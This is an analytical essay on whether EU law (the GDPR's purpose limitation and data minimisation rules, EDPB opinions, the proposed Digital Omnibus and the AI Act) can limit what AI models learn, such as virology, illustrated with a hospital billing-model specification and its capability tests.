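The CNIL also recommends, but does not require, that developers name the riskiest capabilities they foresee and any functions they have excluded by design. Its examples of exclusions include a language model that can handle only short texts and a classifier whose fixed list of categories leaves out emotions. A developer could also exclude help with laboratory work on viruses. However, the CNIL suggests that developers could specify these exclusions at the end of testing. By then the model has already been trained, so the list would describe the model but would not have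 limited what it learned.

*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) addresses necessity for developers who rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis for using personal data without consent. It was issued by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. The developer's interest must first be lawful, precisely stated and not speculative. Its use of the data must then pass the necessity test. Finally, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest.

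The EDPB's example of a possible legitimate interest is developing a conversational agent to assist users, which is a very broad purpose. The necessity test still has some effect, because it considers how much personal data the developer uses. A regulator could ask whether the developer needs phone numbers and home addresses to build the agent. But the test compares ways of building the same broad product, and a regulator applying it would rarely have reason to ask about virology papers.

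### When the law reaches the weights

The GDPR applies to a model's weights only if they contain personal data. If they do not, the model is anonymous, though the GDPR still covers the collection of the training data, the training itself and any personal data that users later enter. Data minimisation can therefore limit what a model retains only if the model is not anonymous.

The EDPB says regulators must judge case by case, from the developer's evidence, whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. It says personal data can remain "absorbed" in the weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model is anonymous only if the chance is insignificant that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, or obtain such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider every method that anyone is reasonably likely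 to use.

That evidence can include measures to limit the personal data collected and tests of resistance to attack, so excess memorisation has legal consequences. Differential privacy would help a developer argue that its model is anonymous, but a general assistant would probably not qualify anyway, because users expect it to know facts about named people. The EDPB says a model designed to answer questions about a specific person with personal data from its training can't be anonymous.

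The opinion also covers unlawfully trained models. If personal data remains in the weights, regulators decide case by case how far the breach affects the developer's later use of the model. Another company that deploys the model should have made an appropriate check that the developer trained it lawfully. But if the developer has made the model anonymous, the earlier breach shouldn't affect the model's later use. This rewards developers for removing personal data, but it also lets a model stay in use even if its developer collected far more data than necessary.

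Courts have faced a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI, holding that song lyrics memorised in a model's weights were copies. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled against the picture agency Getty Images, holding that the weights of Stability AI's image generator were not an "infringing copy" because they didn't store Getty's pictures. The rulings don't directly conflict, because the courts applied different laws to different evidence, but in both cases it mattered whether the weights held particular works.

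Neither copyright law nor the GDPR asks whether the weights hold a dangerous skill.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the part that postponed deadlines in the AI Act took effect in July 2026. The part that would amend the GDPR is not yet law.

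The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. It would leave the GDPR's other principles in force, including data minimisation. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* lists minimisation and an unconditional right to object among the safeguards developers would have to demonstrate.

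The proposal would change more for sensitive data, such as information about health. The EDPB cites a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on data that an organisation collects in bulk and can't separate at the time of collection. If the data includes even one sensitive item and no exception applies, the ruling prohibits processing any of it. A large collection of web pages almost certainly includes a sensitive item.

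The European Commission has proposed an exception for sensitive data that remains in a training set or model even though the model's purpose doesn't require it. Developers would have to take measures to avoid such data and remove any they find. But if removing memorised data would mean re-engineering the model, they could leave it there and prevent it from reaching outputs or other people. The law would thus allow some models to keep data they don't need, and would rely on output controls that someone who stole the model could bypass.

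According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the proposal would also amend the purpose limitation rule itself, in Article 5(1)(b). The Commission would clarify that reuse for research or statistics needs no assessment under Article 6(4), and it says that research can take place in industry as well as universities. A company whose model training counted as research or statistics would then be exempt from the rule on compatible reuse, which Biega and Finck consider the stronger constraint.

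In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion. The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* reports that the two bodies saw no need for a special rule on AI, because developers can already rely on legitimate interest in some cases. They welcomed the idea of an exception for leftover sensitive data but wanted a clearer scope and safeguards throughout a model's life.

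They objected most strongly to a new definition of personal data, under which information would not be personal for an organisation that had no realistic way to identify anyone from it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, points out that the definition affects whether the GDPR applies. Under the Commission's version, a company running somebody else's model might have argued that the weights contained no personal data because it could not realistically identify anyone from them.

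The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, changed its position during the year. In April, a Council draft opposed the article on AI training, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. On 21 October, the Council agreed a negotiating position that includes the article. Cornelißen reports that this version keeps the current definition of personal data but adds that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, would not count as personal for a recipient who couldn't identify the people behind it. The Council also kept a version of the exception for sensitive data.

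The European Parliament has not yet agreed on its own position. Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the Parliament's political camps were still far apart in early October. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects an agreement in February 2027. The Parliament and the Council must then negotiate a final text, so any of these provisions could still change.

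### Disagreement over how much data is necessary

CIPL (2025), a policy centre at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, argues that data minimisation doesn't set a maximum size for a dataset. A huge collection of personal data can be lawful if every item serves the purpose, and even a single item can be excessive if the purpose doesn't require it. CIPL adds that developers may need more data to make a model accurate or to correct bias. For example, the developer of a hiring tool may need data on race and gender to check that the tool treats applicants fairly.

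This is a reasonable reading of "necessary" and fits the evidence that a model may memorise less about each person when it has more examples. That reading is harder to apply to pretraining. CIPL wants more flexibility at that stage, partly because developers often learn which data matters only after testing a model. But a developer who doesn't yet know which data matters can't show that every item is necessary. CIPL also acknowledges that AI's broad uses make it difficult to define a main purpose, and therefore harder to limit data collection.

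The privacy group noyb's *AI* (2026) attacks the Council's text as a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. According to noyb, the new article would make it automatically lawful to use personal data "in the context of AI", including chats and social media posts from decades ago. The group says the safeguards mentioned in the text are existing duties that would apply anyway. The right to object, for instance, would be the GDPR's current one, which applies only in specific cases.

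Cornelißen reads the article as still requiring a company to weigh its interest against those of the people concerned, because it refers to legitimate interest. If that is right, the effect depends on how strictly regulators apply this balancing test, and a vague purpose makes the test easier to pass. Under noyb's reading, companies would hardly need to justify their use of data.

The two sides disagree about how much personal data developers may use, but neither proposes that the GDPR should limit a model's skills.

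### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act comes closer to addressing safety, but it doesn't require developers to train on less data. For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, it requires training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. CIPL points out that meeting this requirement may take large and detailed datasets.

Developers of general-purpose models must document their training data, including how they selected and filtered it, and publish a summary. The Act doesn't require them to leave any subject out. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists filtering training data among its examples of suitable safeguards, along with output filters, refusal training and staged release. The code is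 voluntary, and developers can choose among the safeguards.

A developer could therefore satisfy the Act by letting a model learn virology and controlling its answers, if this reduced the risk enough. The Act limits such a model mainly because of the harm it could do, whatever purpose its developer has stated.

### A purpose for a medical billing model

The approach works much better for a model with one job. Suppose a hospital group wants software to assign billing codes to patients' records. Each code stands for a diagnosis, and the insurer uses the codes to decide what to pay. Before collecting any data, the hospital writes down this purpose:

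*To suggest diagnosis codes for our discharge records, for a trained coder to check before we bill the insurer.*

It then lists the capabilities that the model needs and those that it should not have, with a test for each.

| Capability | Needed or excluded | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a record to the right codes | Needed | Agreement with experienced coders on new records |
| Understanding abbreviations and phrases such as "no sign of pneumonia" | Needed | Accuracy on records chosen for these difficulties |
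| Passing unusual records to a person | Needed | Error rate on the records it keeps |
| Revealing a patient's record | Excluded | Attempts by outside experts to extract training records |
| Recommending treatment | Excluded | Questions about treatment |
| Helping with laboratory work on viruses | Excluded | Questions about virology, before and after fine-tuning |

The hospital can make the software output only codes from the official list, which would stop ordinary users from getting answers about treatment or viruses. But if it built the software from a pretrained language model, the knowledge would still be in the weights. A thief who stole the weights could restore the model's ability to write text, so the testers have to do the same before they ask their questions.

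Next, the hospital chooses its data. It can remove names, addresses and phone numbers. It can also replace dates of birth with ages, which it still needs because some codes apply only to newborn babies. It needs records from every ward because it bills for all of them. A narrower purpose would justify using fewer records. CIPL describes a pharmaceutical company that asked to use the records of every active patient at the medical centres in its prostate cancer research project, although most of those patients didn't have the disease. The CNIL refused the request.

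The hospital should use a learning curve to decide how many records to train on, and set the performance threshold in advance. For rare diagnoses, where the model might have to memorise individual records, the hospital should collect more examples or have its staff assign those codes.

The hospital must also choose a pretrained model. It could fine-tune two models on the same records, one pretrained on everything and one pretrained on data without virology. Suppose the hospital has decided to accept a drop in performance of up to half a percentage point. If the filtered model stays within that limit, the hospital's purpose doesn't justify including virology in the pretraining data.

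The comparison needs a large test set. If both models are right about 90% of the time and the hospital tests each on a separate set of 10,000 codes, chance alone will typically produce a difference of about 0.4 points, almost as large as the permitted loss. With 100,000 codes each, this difference falls to about 0.13 points. Testing both models on the same records would usually reduce it further.

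The law supplies only some of these steps.

| Step | What the law supplies | What needs technical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State the purpose | The duty to state it before collecting data | Nothing |
| Choose the tests and the acceptable loss | No figures | Whether the tests reflect real billing work |
| Choose the patients' data | The necessity test | Results with fewer records and fewer details |
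| Choose the pretrained model | No rule about its skills | Results with and without the excluded subject |
| Check the exclusions | The anonymity test, for personal data only | Extraction attacks, knowledge tests and fine-tuning |
| Review changes | The compatibility test, when personal data is reused | The same tests on the changed model |

The hospital should review the specification before it trains the model further, replaces the pretrained model, publishes the weights or lets anyone use the software for a new purpose, such as helping an insurer predict which patients will be expensive. The GDPR would apply to that reuse if the model still contained personal data. If the model were anonymous, the duty to review would have to come from the hospital's own rules or a new law.

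The Digital Omnibus would do little to help this hospital. Its exception for sensitive data covers only data that the purpose doesn't require, and a billing model requires health records. The hospital would still need one of the GDPR's existing grounds for using them. A developer whose web scrape picked up similar records by accident could rely on the new exception.

### The same procedure for a general assistant

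The developer of a general assistant could copy the purpose that the CNIL accepts: a language model that answers questions, writes, translates and summarises. The developer can test each of these capabilities, but the list of subjects they might cover is open-ended. The purpose also gives no reason to exclude any subject, since it includes answering questions about viruses, for example.

The necessity test can still produce a result, but the result depends almost entirely on how large a drop in score the developer accepts. If questions about pathogens made up 0.85% of a benchmark, which is Wybitul's estimate of their share of real queries, a model that got them all wrong would lose at most 0.85 percentage points. A developer who accepted a one-point loss would find virology unnecessary, while one who accepted only half a point might find it necessary. The one-point limit would probably make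 beekeeping and the history of Iceland unnecessary too.

The procedure therefore produces no useful exclusions when the developer tries to derive them from the purpose. A developer can still exclude virology because it is dangerous, but that decision comes from a list of risks, as in data filtering.

Companies that adapt the assistant usually have narrower purposes. The CNIL tells developers of general-purpose systems to remind these companies to define their purposes as precisely as possible. A hospital that uses the assistant for billing could then write the specification above, but the assistant would already have learned virology in pretraining. If the developer had put virology in a removable module, as GRAM does, that module could be removed to fit the hospital's purpose. Otherwise, the hospital's purpose could only restrict how people use the model.
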